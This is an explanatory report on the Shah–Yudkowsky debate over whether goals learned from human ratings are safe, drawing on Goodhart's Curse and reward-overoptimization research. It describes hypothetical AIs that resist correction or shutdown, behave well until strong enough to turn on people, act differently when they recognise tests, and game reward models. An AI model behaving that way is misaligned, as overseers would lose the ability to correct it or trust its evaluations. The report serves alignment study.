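# Are values learned from human feedback close enough? The disagreement between Rohin Shah and Eliezer Yudkowsky

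## What Shah and Yudkowsky were arguing about

Developers of AI systems often cannot write down exactly what they want a system to do. Instead, they can have people rate the system's behaviour and train it to produce more of what those people rate highly. In November 2021, the researchers Rohin Shah and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about what would happen if developers used this method on systems powerful enough to remake the world. Shah thought the goals those systems learned might be close enough to human ones to avoid a catastrophe, while Yudkowsky thought they almost certainly would not be.

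### The exchange and its record

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep very capable AI from doing great harm, and he is one of the field's best-known pessimists. Shah wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on the same problem. Some years before their discussion, as a PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, he estimated a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention, according to *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*. That estimate was for AI development as a whole, not for the training scheme he discussed with Yudkowsky. It relied on his expectation that progress would be fairly gradual and that researchers would fix safety problems as they came up.

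The conversation grew out of an earlier debate between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo. Shah had drafted a newsletter summary of that debate, and on 6 November 2021 he emailed it to both men for correction. He and Yudkowsky started chatting on a Discord server that day and continued on 7 and 13 November, with Ngo and MIRI's Nate Soares joining in. The last session ended with a question from Shah, which Yudkowsky answered on 21 February 2022. MIRI published the full log a week later as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, and the discussion page *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* invited readers to question the participants on 2 March.

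Shah also gave his own opinion in the draft, and he agreed with Yudkowsky on much of the argument. He accepted that high-impact plans require what both called consequentialist reasoning, which meant forecasting what might happen, weighing the outcomes and searching for ways around obstacles. He also accepted that people would build systems that reason this way, and that this was a major thing to be afraid of. But he wrote that such reasoning is dangerous only to the extent that somebody has aimed it at a bad goal, and he found it "non-trivially probable" that the goal would be good enough even without much effort on alignment. He had two further reasons for optimism (partial safety measures might hold for long enough, and people might coordinate to avoid the riskiest projects), but this report focuses on the one about goals.

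Yudkowsky objected to the draft's first lines, where Shah had introduced a summary with the words "His main argument". He asked people to stop calling anything his main argument unless he had called it that himself. He had been answering Ngo's questions, and would have emphasized different points if asked different questions. This matters for anyone reconstructing his case. For example, the claim that "even small errors are fatal" appears in the log in Shah's words, as one of four arguments Shah could imagine for expecting bad goals. Shah added that he understood the four arguments but was not saying he agreed with them.

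### How ratings become an objective

Suppose a user asks a chat system what to do about a landlord who has kept a deposit for two months. The system drafts two replies. Reply A lists the usual steps and tells the user to look up the local deadline. Reply B names a statute and an exact deadline with complete confidence. A rater reads both and picks one.

Developers collect many choices like this and use them to fit a second model, which gives every reply a score. In the common version, if replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of 0.8 for A means about 69%. Developers then adjust the original system so that its replies get higher scores. No person reads most of the replies it produces at this stage, because the second model scores them instead.

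Now suppose that the statute in reply B does not exist, and that the rater, who is in a hurry and likes a definite answer, picks B anyway. "What people want" could then refer to several different things:

- The true values, V, are what people would want an outcome to be judged by, if they judged without error. V favours reply A.
- The feedback function is whatever process in the raters produces the ratings, errors included. Here it favours reply B.
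- The learned objective, U, is what the trained system in fact pursues, or the learned score that developers optimize it against. U might track V despite the occasional bad rating. It might track the feedback function, and so favour replies that sound sure of themselves. Or it might track neither, and favour any reply with a statute number in it.

The letters V and U come from Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on a reference site where Yudkowsky had set out many of his ideas years before the debate. V stands for humans' true values, and U for the utility function that an AI ends up with after people have tried to convey V to it. The feedback function comes from the 2021 conversation, in which Yudkowsky spoke of "the actual function the human is using to generate the feedback". The two senses of U, the AI's utility function and the feedback function, can also differ, since a system may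 earn high scores during training while pursuing something that merely correlates with high scores there.

### The scenario

Shah complained that stories of AI catastrophe tend to be vague about how people built the system and why its goals were bad, the parts that interested him most. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine a much larger-scale system a lot like MuZero, a DeepMind program that had learned board games and Atari games by planning inside its own model of each game. Its developers would have it play all the video games, predict text and images, solve randomly generated puzzles and carry out simple tasks with robots and webcams. From this, the system would acquire planning ability, general knowledge and an understanding of the humans who write text. Shah doubted that this would happen as fast as Yudkowsky supposed, but he was willing to assume it.

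Yudkowsky argued that people could not train a system on the momentous task they wanted it to do. His usual example was designing nanosystems, machines that place atoms one by one according to instructions that no human could check. Nobody can ask for a billion nanosystems, label the ones that wiped out humanity as bad and train on the labels. Shah asked whether the problem was the "nearest unblocked strategy", Yudkowsky's term for the close substitute that an optimizer finds when its designers penalize one bad plan. Yudkowsky said it was not, because the first output from a system at that level kills everyone, and then "there is nobody left to label the data". He added that, separately, training by reinforcement needs some good outputs to reinforce, and that raters may be unable to tell the good designs from the bad.

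Nearest unblocked strategy comes up only here in the log, and Yudkowsky set it aside. The related term "edge instantiation", for the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be a strange extreme that nobody meant, never comes up. Both ideas come from his Arbital writings and bear on the dispute, but they are not the case he made to Shah.

Shah proposed instead collecting the ratings in settings where people could survive the system's mistakes. After its general training, the system would reply to tweets, emails and other messages, and users would rate the replies, perhaps by comparing one with another. The real training set would be more varied but would not include nanosystems. Both men assumed that the system at this stage could not wreck the world merely by having people read its text. Yudkowsky called such settings "weak-safe" domains, where the AI is not smart enough to do much damage,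 and people can label its output fairly well because it is not smart enough to fool them. Both conditions depend on the system being weak, so a large gain in ability could remove them together.

A system confined to those domains could not do what Yudkowsky thought necessary. He assumed that someone would have to use advanced AI for a "pivotal act", something big enough to stop a later, more careless developer from destroying the world. When Shah mentioned more modest uses, such as help with literature reviews, Yudkowsky replied that if literature reviews could save the world, people should already be spending at least $50 million on them. Shah agreed that literature reviews were not the main thing, but he thought AI tools for inspecting other AI systems would reduce the risk significantly. Yudkowsky expected such tools to show people more clearly that a system was dangerous without giving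 them any way to change it.

So the scheme involves a jump from rated replies to ordinary messages to unrated work of enormous consequence. That last kind of work is out of distribution, meaning unlike the situations people trained the system on. Yudkowsky stressed that this jump was far larger than the one from one video game to another. Shah answered that unfamiliarity alone proves little, since nobody would conclude that a robot trained only on driving blue cars must be bad at driving red ones. Yudkowsky agreed at once, saying that humans had generalized from the savannah to the vacuum of space. He worried about which parts of the training would carry over: "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail."

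### What corrigibility was for

Shah and Yudkowsky took some time to realize that they meant different things by "corrigibility". Yudkowsky, who had introduced the term, uses it for the properties that keep a system from "wanting to kill you after you didn't build it exactly right". A corrigible system in this sense accepts correction and shutdown even when its builders have made mistakes in it.

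Shah had been thinking of a system that learns what people want, such as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine starts out uncertain about the human's utility function and treats human behaviour as evidence about it. While it is still unsure, the machine asks useful questions and takes great care over irreversible actions. Yudkowsky pointed out that once the machine has learned what it can, it acts on its conclusions and no longer lets anyone stop it, which is fatal unless it has arrived at V. Soares explained that corrigibility is meant to let people survive a botched first attempt. Shah accepted the distinction and separated the two aims in his notes the next day.

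Soares also named three reasons why a young, weak AI might accept a correction. It might be corrigible. It might be pursuing goodness and agree with the correction for now. Or it might be pursuing something else and have worked out that resisting would risk a shutdown. In a weak-safe domain, all three could produce the same replies and so the same ratings, which is much of why good conduct there is weak evidence of the AI's motives.

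Yudkowsky expected corrigibility to fail because MIRI and others had looked for a utility function that would let people shut an AI down without also giving the AI a motive to cause the shutdown, and had not found one. Shah was not persuaded that a powerful AI had to be coherent in a way that ruled corrigibility out. The failed search is some evidence that the problem is hard, but it is far from proof that the problem is impossible, and Yudkowsky did not claim to have such a proof. When Ngo recalled him saying that such things were possible but really hard, Yudkowsky added that they were hard to do correctly on the first try, when a failed attempt kills you.

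This is also why the distance between U and V matters so much. If a powerful system were corrigible, its builders could switch it off and try again after discovering that U was wrong; otherwise, the first U it acts on has to be good enough.

### Two levels of confidence

Shah described the scheme as "neither confidently safe nor confidently unsafe", and described Yudkowsky's view as "confidently unsafe". Neither gave a number, but Yudkowsky thought catastrophe was nearly certain, while Shah held only that its probability was not overwhelming. Shah was not recommending the scheme. When Yudkowsky began a sentence with "so what you want to do", Shah said that this put it a bit strongly, and that he had offered a scenario he could not prove unsafe but did not strongly believe to be safe. On 7 November, Yudkowsky listed much the same idea among the "shallow ideas" that he could produce in quantity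 and did not think could save the world.

Shah and Yudkowsky therefore have different things to prove. Shah never said that the scheme guarantees safety, so showing that it doesn't would not refute him. Yudkowsky needs an argument that failure is nearly certain, and Shah kept asking for one. Shah said he could understand each point as a reason why *guaranteed* success would need more work, but not as a reason to expect near-certain death.

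Part of Yudkowsky's reply was about who should bear the burden of proof. He said that rockets explode even when their designers have made no unusual mistake, because the strains and temperatures are large compared with what the materials can bear. Under forces that strong, he argued, surprises are mostly bad. The comparison is a fair reason to distrust an untested design, but it is less useful for estimating how likely this particular design is to fail. Engineers can compare a strain with the strength of steel, and nobody in the conversation had a similar measurement for learned goals.

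By 13 November Shah had said that he too would be very pessimistic if superintelligence was coming soon, if it would pursue a misaligned goal by default, and if nobody had a realistic technical way to prevent that. He did not believe the second or third condition. He was willing to assume that a system could cause an existential catastrophe, but wanted to know why anyone should expect it to use its abilities for a bad goal.

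Shah and Yudkowsky were arguing about three questions, which are easy to confuse because each concerns a way a system could do something terrible that its developers never asked for.

One question is whether training makes the system pursue the right concepts. A system trained on a lot of human text may well have a concept of honest advice, but training it on ratings of replies about deposits won't necessarily make it pursue honest advice.

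One question is whether optimization magnifies small errors. If U matches V on nearly every ordinary reply, the remaining mismatch may stay harmless, or a strong search for the highest score may select replies where U and V differ.

Another question is whether the feedback itself is the wrong target. The rater who picked the invented statute made a mistake, and a system that learned the feedback function perfectly would learn that mistake as part of its goal.

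## Shah's case that the learned values could be good enough

Shah explained his optimism about AI goals in parts, at different times and to different people. The parts fit together roughly as follows. A capable model already has human concepts before anyone rates its replies. Ratings may then connect its goals to those concepts closely enough. Developers can inspect and test the system before it is powerful and catch much of what went wrong. Critics point out that nobody can guarantee any of this, but that does not show that disaster is nearly certain.

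### Concepts from pretraining

Language models start with a long stage of predicting text, called pretraining, and it is hard to predict what people write without some grasp of honesty, bluffing and blame. They therefore don't have to learn what honest advice is from ratings alone. Shah supposed that a human-level general AI would understand such concepts before anyone trained it on ratings. He asked Yudkowsky whether it would be "really so shocking" if training then hooked up those concepts in the right way. He did not predict this of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, because he thought it lacked the relevant concepts.

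In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Shah gave a reason to expect AI systems to learn human-like concepts. A system with a narrow task can rely on odd features, such as the "lemon tennis balls" detector he mentioned in an image classifier. Features like that stop being useful when the task broadens, while the concepts of agency, wanting and deception help to predict almost anything that people do. Shah said it was his raw intuition that AI systems would probably use human concepts before eventually moving past them.

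Soares thought that training favoured ability over values. He told Shah that training on any problem reinforces the habits of thought that solve problems, whereas human values are not latent in the problems and have no simple boundary. Shah replied that a lot of human values are latent in internet text, and that training on human feedback is not very far removed from them. Soares's argument seems stronger for a system trained on video games and puzzles, and Shah's for one trained on text.

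So it matters which kind of system becomes powerful, and in 2021 both men doubted that it would be one trained only on text. Yudkowsky thought such a model might never learn to do science. Humans reached engineering through handaxes and building blocks, and he saw no similar series of small steps for a system that only learned to write what people like. He expected a successor of MuZero to end the world first. Shah thought a text model would eventually learn to do science but would probably not be competitive.

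Models descended from text predictors have since done much better than that. Developers also train these models on images and on tasks that a computer can check, so nobody has cleanly tested Yudkowsky's doubt about text and ratings alone. Still, the most capable systems have learned a great many human concepts, as Shah's case requires. Yudkowsky had already said that if a modified text model did learn such work, it would go wrong in the same ways as his game-player.

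### Knowing human values and pursuing them

In an early essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined someone wishing for their mother to get out of a burning building. If they wish only for her to be farther from the building's centre, throwing her out of it would count as success. But they also care about her health and many other things the wish left out.

GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could easily explain what is wrong with throwing her out. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this kind of ability should lead Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues to think alignment is easier than they had believed. He separated the task of producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does from the task of making an AI care about that function. He thought the first task was well on its way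 to being solved, because GPT-4 usually gives a sensible answer when asked whether an outcome is good. He also collected passages in which MIRI staff had described the first task as hard. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI to be ignorant of them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thinks prediction is the easy part, and that the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into what the AI wants. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. He makes the same distinction in a note he added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Soares had already said, in a remark Barnett quoted, that of course an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what people value, but "the hard bit is in making it care". Their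 colleague Rob Bensinger had conceded the smaller point that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such language ability before AI matched humans at general science.

Barnett complained that Yudkowsky had answered a claim Barnett never made, and the text of the essay shows he was right. But giving people a judge to consult does not determine what a trained system will pursue. One commenter pointed out that a short program could also phone a random stranger and ask what is good. Developers would still have to train another system against the judge's answers, and that system might find outcomes that the judge overrates, a problem known as Goodhart's Curse.

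Another commenter asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences rather than having them. Nobody in the discussion could look inside the model to check. Barnett later restated his point in terms of behaviour, saying that language models usually do what the user meant and do not take instructions to a literal extreme. This is better evidence for Shah than GPT-4's answers to moral questions, because it concerns what models do. But most of this evidence comes from weak-safe domains, where a system with other goals might behave just as well.

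Shah had also mentioned to Yudkowsky the reply that a superintelligence will know about human values anyway, so "pointing at them shouldn't take that many more bits". Suppose a model has a million concepts. Picking out one takes about 20 bits, since 2^20 is roughly a million, while describing honest advice from scratch would take vastly more. But as someone pointed out in the debate over Barnett's essay, a better model of the world also makes the wrong goals easier to point to. Picking out "advice a hurried rater would approve of" takes about 20 bits too. A rating that compares two replies provides at most one bit, and it provides no information about which of two concepts to choose if both favour the same reply. A million ratings of ordinary replies could leave that choice open, while a few from raters who looked up the invented statute might settle it.

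### How close is close enough

Shah was tentative about whether ratings would make the connection. On 13 November he granted that a system would not learn exactly the function behind the feedback, and said he had about five contrived examples of that. Then he reconsidered, writing that maybe it would learn the function after all, "well enough that the inaccuracies don't matter much". A week earlier he had said it would not hugely shock him if what people want were natural enough for an AI to pick up from weak-safe domains alone. Learning the function behind the feedback would also mean learning the raters' mistakes, which Shah hoped to reduce by giving the raters AI assistance.

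How closely U must match V depends on what the AI does. If it is going to arrange the whole future according to its own values, U has to match V on outcomes that nobody has imagined. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* proposes the lower bar of reliably rejecting chances to go rogue. Motives about actions could be enough to meet it, even if the AI did not share people's long-term aims or think in especially human-like concepts. Shah's case is much easier to make at this lower bar because there is far less to get right, though the AI would still have to refuse in situations unlike those in training.

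Right after suggesting that the inaccuracies might not matter, Shah said his relative optimism really came from doubting that advanced AI must be so coherent that corrigibility cannot work. He had explained the idea to AI Impacts in 2019. Classic arguments for AI risk assume a machine with two parts, a goal and a general intelligence that will serve any goal plugged into it. Shah thought training produces something more like a mishmash of heuristics that tend to earn reward, which, like a person, cannot be split neatly into goal and intelligence. Asked why this would make AI safer, he said "I don't know that it does". But it made him less confident in the classic arguments, and it suggested that people might find such a system easier to correct.

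Soares didn't expect the mishmash to last, because he thought ordinary training across many domains would itself favour thinking organized around a goal. Neither he nor Shah could point to a system both powerful enough and well enough understood to settle the question. If Shah is right about coherence, the learned values can be a good deal worse and still be good enough, because people would be able to correct them.

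Shah granted that an AI built on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game, eventually stops deferring, but he saw no reason to think it would not have learned what people actually want by then. Yudkowsky answered that this depends on the AI's starting assumptions about how behaviour reflects values, and that nobody knows a set of assumptions that would lead it to the true values, given enough observation. A weak version of such an AI would grab the hand of someone about to fall off a cliff, because saving people looks good under most guesses about human values, while a strong version would act on whatever it finally concluded. Shah replied that he did not have the right assumptions either, but he believed that some fairly simple set would lead close enough to goodness to avoid catastrophe. He wanted only to establish that a coherent AI could aim to learn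 what people want, and Yudkowsky agreed that it could. Assistance games therefore remain a respectable target for training, but the hard problem of how to interpret human behaviour is still unsolved.

### Testing before the system is powerful

Shah's optimism did not depend on getting the goal right on the first attempt. He told AI Impacts that he expected AI to progress gradually, and so expected smaller failures before fatal ones. He thought any extinction caused by a misaligned AI would almost certainly involve the AI deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had seen a milder deception first.

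He defended the same view in an exchange with Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher. Shah had written that if an AI learned an okay notion of being helpful, "we're probably fine". Demski joked that people at MIRI take those words as a strong sign that things are not fine, and added that a system slightly smarter than any human, with somewhat wrong values, could do a lot of subtle damage. Shah objected that this scenario assumes the failure has already happened. He argued that developers building a system with, loosely speaking, five times human intelligence can inspect its thought patterns, spend a long time evaluating its decisions, try it on hypothetical cases and use earlier versions to help them understand later ones. Any bad optimization that "sneaks through" these checks, he said, probably has little effect on what the system does, because otherwise the developers would have caught it.

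Demski's main worry was that the developers might be wrong about the five. GPT-3 could imitate many kinds of people, so it evidently knew more than any one of its answers showed, and Demski described it as "playing dumb". Tests suited to the system developers think they have may fail on the one they have. Shah said this made sense and that he should not have picked that number. He hoped instead for techniques that keep working while computing power, data and model size grow by several orders of magnitude. He thought a method need not work at every level of ability, as long as people can notice when it stops working and fix it. This assumes there is no treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to. That is a large assumption, because a system planning such a turn would also be hiding the signs that the method had stopped working.

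Suppose developers test a model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and it misbehaves in 40% of the scenarios, while its successor misbehaves in only 3%. This would be the kind of progress Shah predicted, in which developers find a fault while it is still survivable and the next model shows much less of it.

But suppose also that in 95% of the scenarios, the successor considers that it might be in a test. If it never misbehaves in those scenarios, a 3% rate overall means that it misbehaves in 60% of the rest (3 divided by 5). If it misbehaves only in those scenarios, its rate in the rest is zero. The sandbox result is compatible with either. A model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily act differently because of it, and the fall from 40% may well reflect better motives. But the fall could also reflect a better ability to recognise tests, and the 3% rate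 alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

Yudkowsky accepted that early tests can teach something. His example was the Dartmouth project of the 1950s, which hoped to make major progress towards thinking machines in one summer. The researchers learned from its failure that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but not how to build such a machine two years later. Shah needs tests to do more than this, both revealing the fault and showing whether a fix removed it or only taught the system when to hide it.

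### From "unproven" to "nearly certain"

Shah acknowledged that these arguments fall well short of proving safety, but he disagreed that doom was therefore nearly certain. He described to Yudkowsky an uncharitable reading, which he did not endorse, that Yudkowsky and Soares have a "Murphy bias" and assume the worst wherever nobody has an ironclad argument for safety. Shah had tried to construct strong arguments for doom himself, but kept finding replies to them. For instance, if the plan amounts to praying that good behaviour will generalize, it might generalize. He wrote that surviving that way would involve luck and would not reflect well on our civilization, but that it did not seem as improbable as the word "miracle" implied.

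Yudkowsky answered that people's expected case tends to look like their best case, and that reality usually turns out worse than their worst case. Like his comparison with rockets, this is a reason to be less optimistic, but it does not establish how much less. Demski had made the related point that nobody can build reliable knowledge out of many "it's probably fine" arguments, and Shah agreed that "probably fine" was not enough evidence. Developers deciding whether to switch a system on should hold themselves to Demski's standard, but someone estimating the chance of disaster has to count the ways things could go right by luck.

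In December 2022, Shah said it was less likely than not that AI would get out of control and cause extinction or something similar, while Connor Leahy, of the AI company Conjecture, put the chance at 90%. When Shah sketched a future in which better oversight tools arrive in time, Leahy complained that the story left all the difficulty for the future.

The chance of disaster depends heavily on whether Shah's safeguards would fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that the learned values are close enough, a 30% chance that corrigibility holds if they are not, and a 30% chance that testing catches the problem in time if both fail. The chance of disaster is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. But a system that pursued other goals and recognized when it was being tested could defeat all three safeguards at once. If most failures were of that kind, the chance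 would be closer to 70%. Even 70% is far from near-certainty, which Yudkowsky could justify only with a reason to think that each safeguard almost always fails, or that something which defeats them all almost always arises.

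## Why strong optimization might turn small errors into disasters

The AI's own strength could defeat several safeguards at once. A more capable system can search through more plans for the one that scores highest on U, and some of the plans it finds may score much higher than they should. Yudkowsky's Arbital entries on edge instantiation, Goodhart's Curse and nearest unblocked strategy set out this argument.

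### Three ideas from Arbital

Edge instantiation is the claim that the highest-scoring solution tends to lie at an extreme. The researcher Bill Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. His *Edge instantiation* attributes this outcome to maximization, and not just to the ambiguity of the word "smile". The largest possible number of smiles requires the smallest possible smile, so maximizing the count pushes the size to an extreme. The same can happen to anything the score leaves out.

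In his other example, someone tells an AI to fill a cauldron. The person has four buckets of water in mind, but if the AI's score rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher and the workshop floods. Capping the score doesn't obviously help. Even if four buckets score 1 and nothing scores more, the AI can raise its chance of scoring 1 from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron.

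Goodhart's Curse explains why a search tends to find mistakes in U. An option can score highly because it is good or because U overrates it, and the option with the highest score usually has it for both reasons. So even if U is right on average, it probably overrates that option. This can happen even if the AI isn't looking for loopholes.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes what can happen when people try to fix an AI's mistakes one at a time. In its example, an AI whose goal is to make people happy starts by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish. When it becomes smart enough to think of heroin, it plans to give people heroin. Its programmers notice in time and add a penalty of 100 points, so it plans to use cocaine instead. They penalize every drug on the legal schedule, and it sets out to invent a new one, because each penalty removes a plan without removing what made the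 plan score well. After several more rounds it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and all seems well. Then it becomes too capable for anyone to edit, and it notices that it could alter people's brains so that they produce opiates on their own.

These arguments apply only if the AI actually searches for the highest score, the domain is rich, and the values are too complex for the designers to state in full. Noughts and crosses is too simple a domain. If a program is forbidden to use the centre square, its programmers can check the other eight and see that none of them works almost like the centre. Chess has a goal that is easy to state in full, since the rules define checkmate exactly, so programmers don't have to keep patching the program's definition of winning.

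Shah's hopes about pretraining are relevant to the last of these premises. If a model already has a good concept of what people value, "fill the cauldron, but not in a way we'd hate" could be a short instruction. Arbital grants that this would work for an AI whose goals covered everything people care about, but predicts that a set of human-labelled examples would not give an AI such goals.

### How a search finds the errors

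Yudkowsky illustrates the curse with ten options. Five are truly worth 10 each, and the chooser's estimates of them contain random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The other five are truly worth −20 each, and the noise in their estimates has a standard deviation of 100. None of the estimates is biased.

The highest estimate among the good options is typically about 12. A bad option needs an error of +32 to beat that, which is about a third of a standard deviation, so each bad option has about a 37% chance of doing so. The chance that all five fall short is about 0.63^5, or 10%, so choosing the highest estimate picks a bad option about 90% of the time. On average, the chosen option has an estimated value of nearly 100 and a true value of about −17.

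Searching over more options makes this worse. The chooser would pick the bad option 38% of the time if there were one of each kind, but would almost always pick a bad one if there were fifty of each.

A known remedy is to distrust high estimates from noisy sources. A chooser who expected values of around 0, give or take 20, and who knew how noisy each estimate was, would mark an estimate of 97 in the noisy group down to about 4. An estimate of 12 in the other group would barely change, so the chooser would pick a good option. But this requires knowing which estimates are noisy. Yudkowsky thought that a wide enough search would also find the flaws in that knowledge, and that the same problem would arise for an AI whose designers told it to treat U as only an estimate of V.

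He also gives a case where stronger optimization still helps. Suppose U and V are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. An option with a U of 5 has an expected V of 4, so U overstates V by 1 on average. The overstatement grows as the search finds options with higher U, but expected V grows too, so choosing the highest U is the right policy however strong the search is. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the exact conditions for the curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way".

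It helps to be exact about what "small errors" means. If U is never wrong by more than some amount ε, on any option at all, then the option with the highest U is worth at most 2ε less than the best one available:

V(chosen) ≥ U(chosen) − ε ≥ U(best) − ε ≥ V(best) − 2ε.

No amount of search changes this, so errors that are small everywhere cannot cause a disaster in this way. The argument works only if the errors are small on the options people have looked at and large on some option that the search can reach. For example, U could match V on every ordinary reply to the tenant with the missing deposit and still give an enormous score to some reply that no rater has seen.

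### What the theorems add

Large errors can arise when U leaves out something that people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, with the example of a site that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and V is the sum of the four. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers measure only revenue and engagement, and U is the sum of those two.

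Say revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, which makes V 16. As the optimizer shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, V first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. But U can still go higher, so the optimizer continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. V is then about 14, lower than at the start.

This is a worse site but hardly a catastrophe. To get unlimited losses, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible, given the limits on resources, or bad according to V. If at least one attribute omitted from U can also fall far enough, optimizing a fixed U eventually takes V below any given level.

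Giving something too little weight can be much less harmful than leaving it out. If U gave diversity and well-being half their proper weight, the optimizer in the example would reach a V of about 19 out of a possible 20. This helps Shah's case, because a system trained on human text is more likely to give well-being the wrong weight than to lack the concept.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that people can avoid the loss by revising U regularly as the world changes. This works only if the optimizer changes things no faster than people can react and doesn't stop them from revising U. So the remedy depends on corrigibility, which Yudkowsky expected to fail.

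In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa study a milder problem, where U is V plus an error independent of V. The outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If the error has a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, large errors are so rare that an extremely high U is hard to reach unless V is high too, and V keeps rising as the search gets stronger. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, very large errors are common enough to account for nearly all the extreme scores, and V ends up no better than average (unless V is also heavy-tailed).

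In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, "catastrophic" means only that the search achieves nothing. Its two writers explained in the discussion of the paper that they took the word from "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, and that their assumptions do not imply unboundedly bad outcomes.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, extended the result to training from human feedback. Developers usually penalize a system for drifting too far from the original model. They measure the drift with KL divergence, which is zero when both models give every reply the same probability and grows as those probabilities diverge. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a system can still get an arbitrarily high average score by very rarely giving a reply that U wildly overrates, with almost no drift and no gain in usefulness. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, which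 is mildly reassuring.

The reassuring result assumes that the errors are independent of V, and that assumption looks weakest out of distribution. Raters compare ordinary replies, and the size of U's errors on those is little evidence of how large its errors are elsewhere. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant describe how selection can lead to regions where the relationship between a measure and the goal collapses.

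Light tails don't help much if the error isn't independent of V. Suppose V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and U adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, but only for options whose V is between −1 and 1. If every option had this error, expected V would rise by 1 for every 5-point increase in U. But because only these middling options have it, nearly all the very high scores belong to middling options with large errors, and expected V levels off at about 1.

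In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) come closer to the sort of claim Yudkowsky needs. They ask how much information about V designers must put into a fixed score for outcomes before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. In their simplest case, the number of bits is at least 1/p times a factor that grows as safe outcomes become rarer, where p is the chance that any particular outcome is attainable. If 1% of outcomes are safe and the agent must reach a safe one at least half the time, the factor is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, the designers need at least about 2.3 million bits, because the score must identify a safe outcome among whichever ones turn out to be attainable.

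However, this theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which rules out the generalization that Shah was counting on. Marklund and colleagues also consider clusters of outcomes that share a value. They argue that the number of bits would still be huge, assuming that similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. But a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in a cluster as broad as "nobody gets hurt", and in that case the theorem would require only a few bits. So the result is a serious warning about agents that can't generalize about values, but it leaves open how well models generalize after training.

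### Whether a capable AI would search this way

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thought the argument from Goodhart's Curse proved too much, because it would also apply to him. He cares about his brother, presumably imperfectly. If strong optimization turned every imperfection into a disaster, a much smarter Turner would create a future that his brother deeply regretted, which Turner thought was plainly false. He would not rate a trillion plans and carry out the top one, because he already knows that this procedure selects plans that fool his own judgment. He would also avoid changing himself into someone who would use it.

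Turner wrote this as a dialogue with an imagined Yudkowsky, who replies that humans don't search hard enough to bring out the worst of the curse. One reader pointed out that Turner's sense of having strayed from his brother's wishes is also an imperfect measure, and might fail to warn him. Another doubted that someone with unlimited power in the Middle Ages would have been good for their family, given medieval ideas about what was good for people.

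Turner later called his presentation somewhat confused, but the caution he describes, distrusting a plan that looks too good, is a real alternative to picking the plan with the highest score. His example counts against the claim that any imperfection is fatal. It is weaker evidence about AI, because nobody has seen what a person would do with vastly greater intelligence, and a trained system may not share people's caution.

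A commenter on Arbital had raised a related doubt, saying that sensible people would not build an AI to maximize something with a list of exceptions. Yudkowsky answered that he would bet on other designs also maximizing over a rich space at some point. One such point is training, which favours whatever behaviour the reward model scores most highly, even if the resulting system never searches for a maximum itself. Researchers have measured the effects of this training.

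### What happens in training

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters so that they had a version of V they could compute. They trained proxy models on the gold model's labels and optimized against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n replies and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. As they optimized harder, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

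The gold score followed d(α − βd) under best-of-n sampling, which keeps the best of n replies, and d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The constant α reflects how much the optimization helps at first, and β how fast the benefit wears off. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5.

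Penalizing drift did not measurably improve the gold score the systems could reach at a given distance. Larger systems gained less from optimization than smaller ones but overoptimized by about the same amount. This is some evidence against the idea that greater ability always makes the curse worse, though all of these systems were far weaker than current ones.

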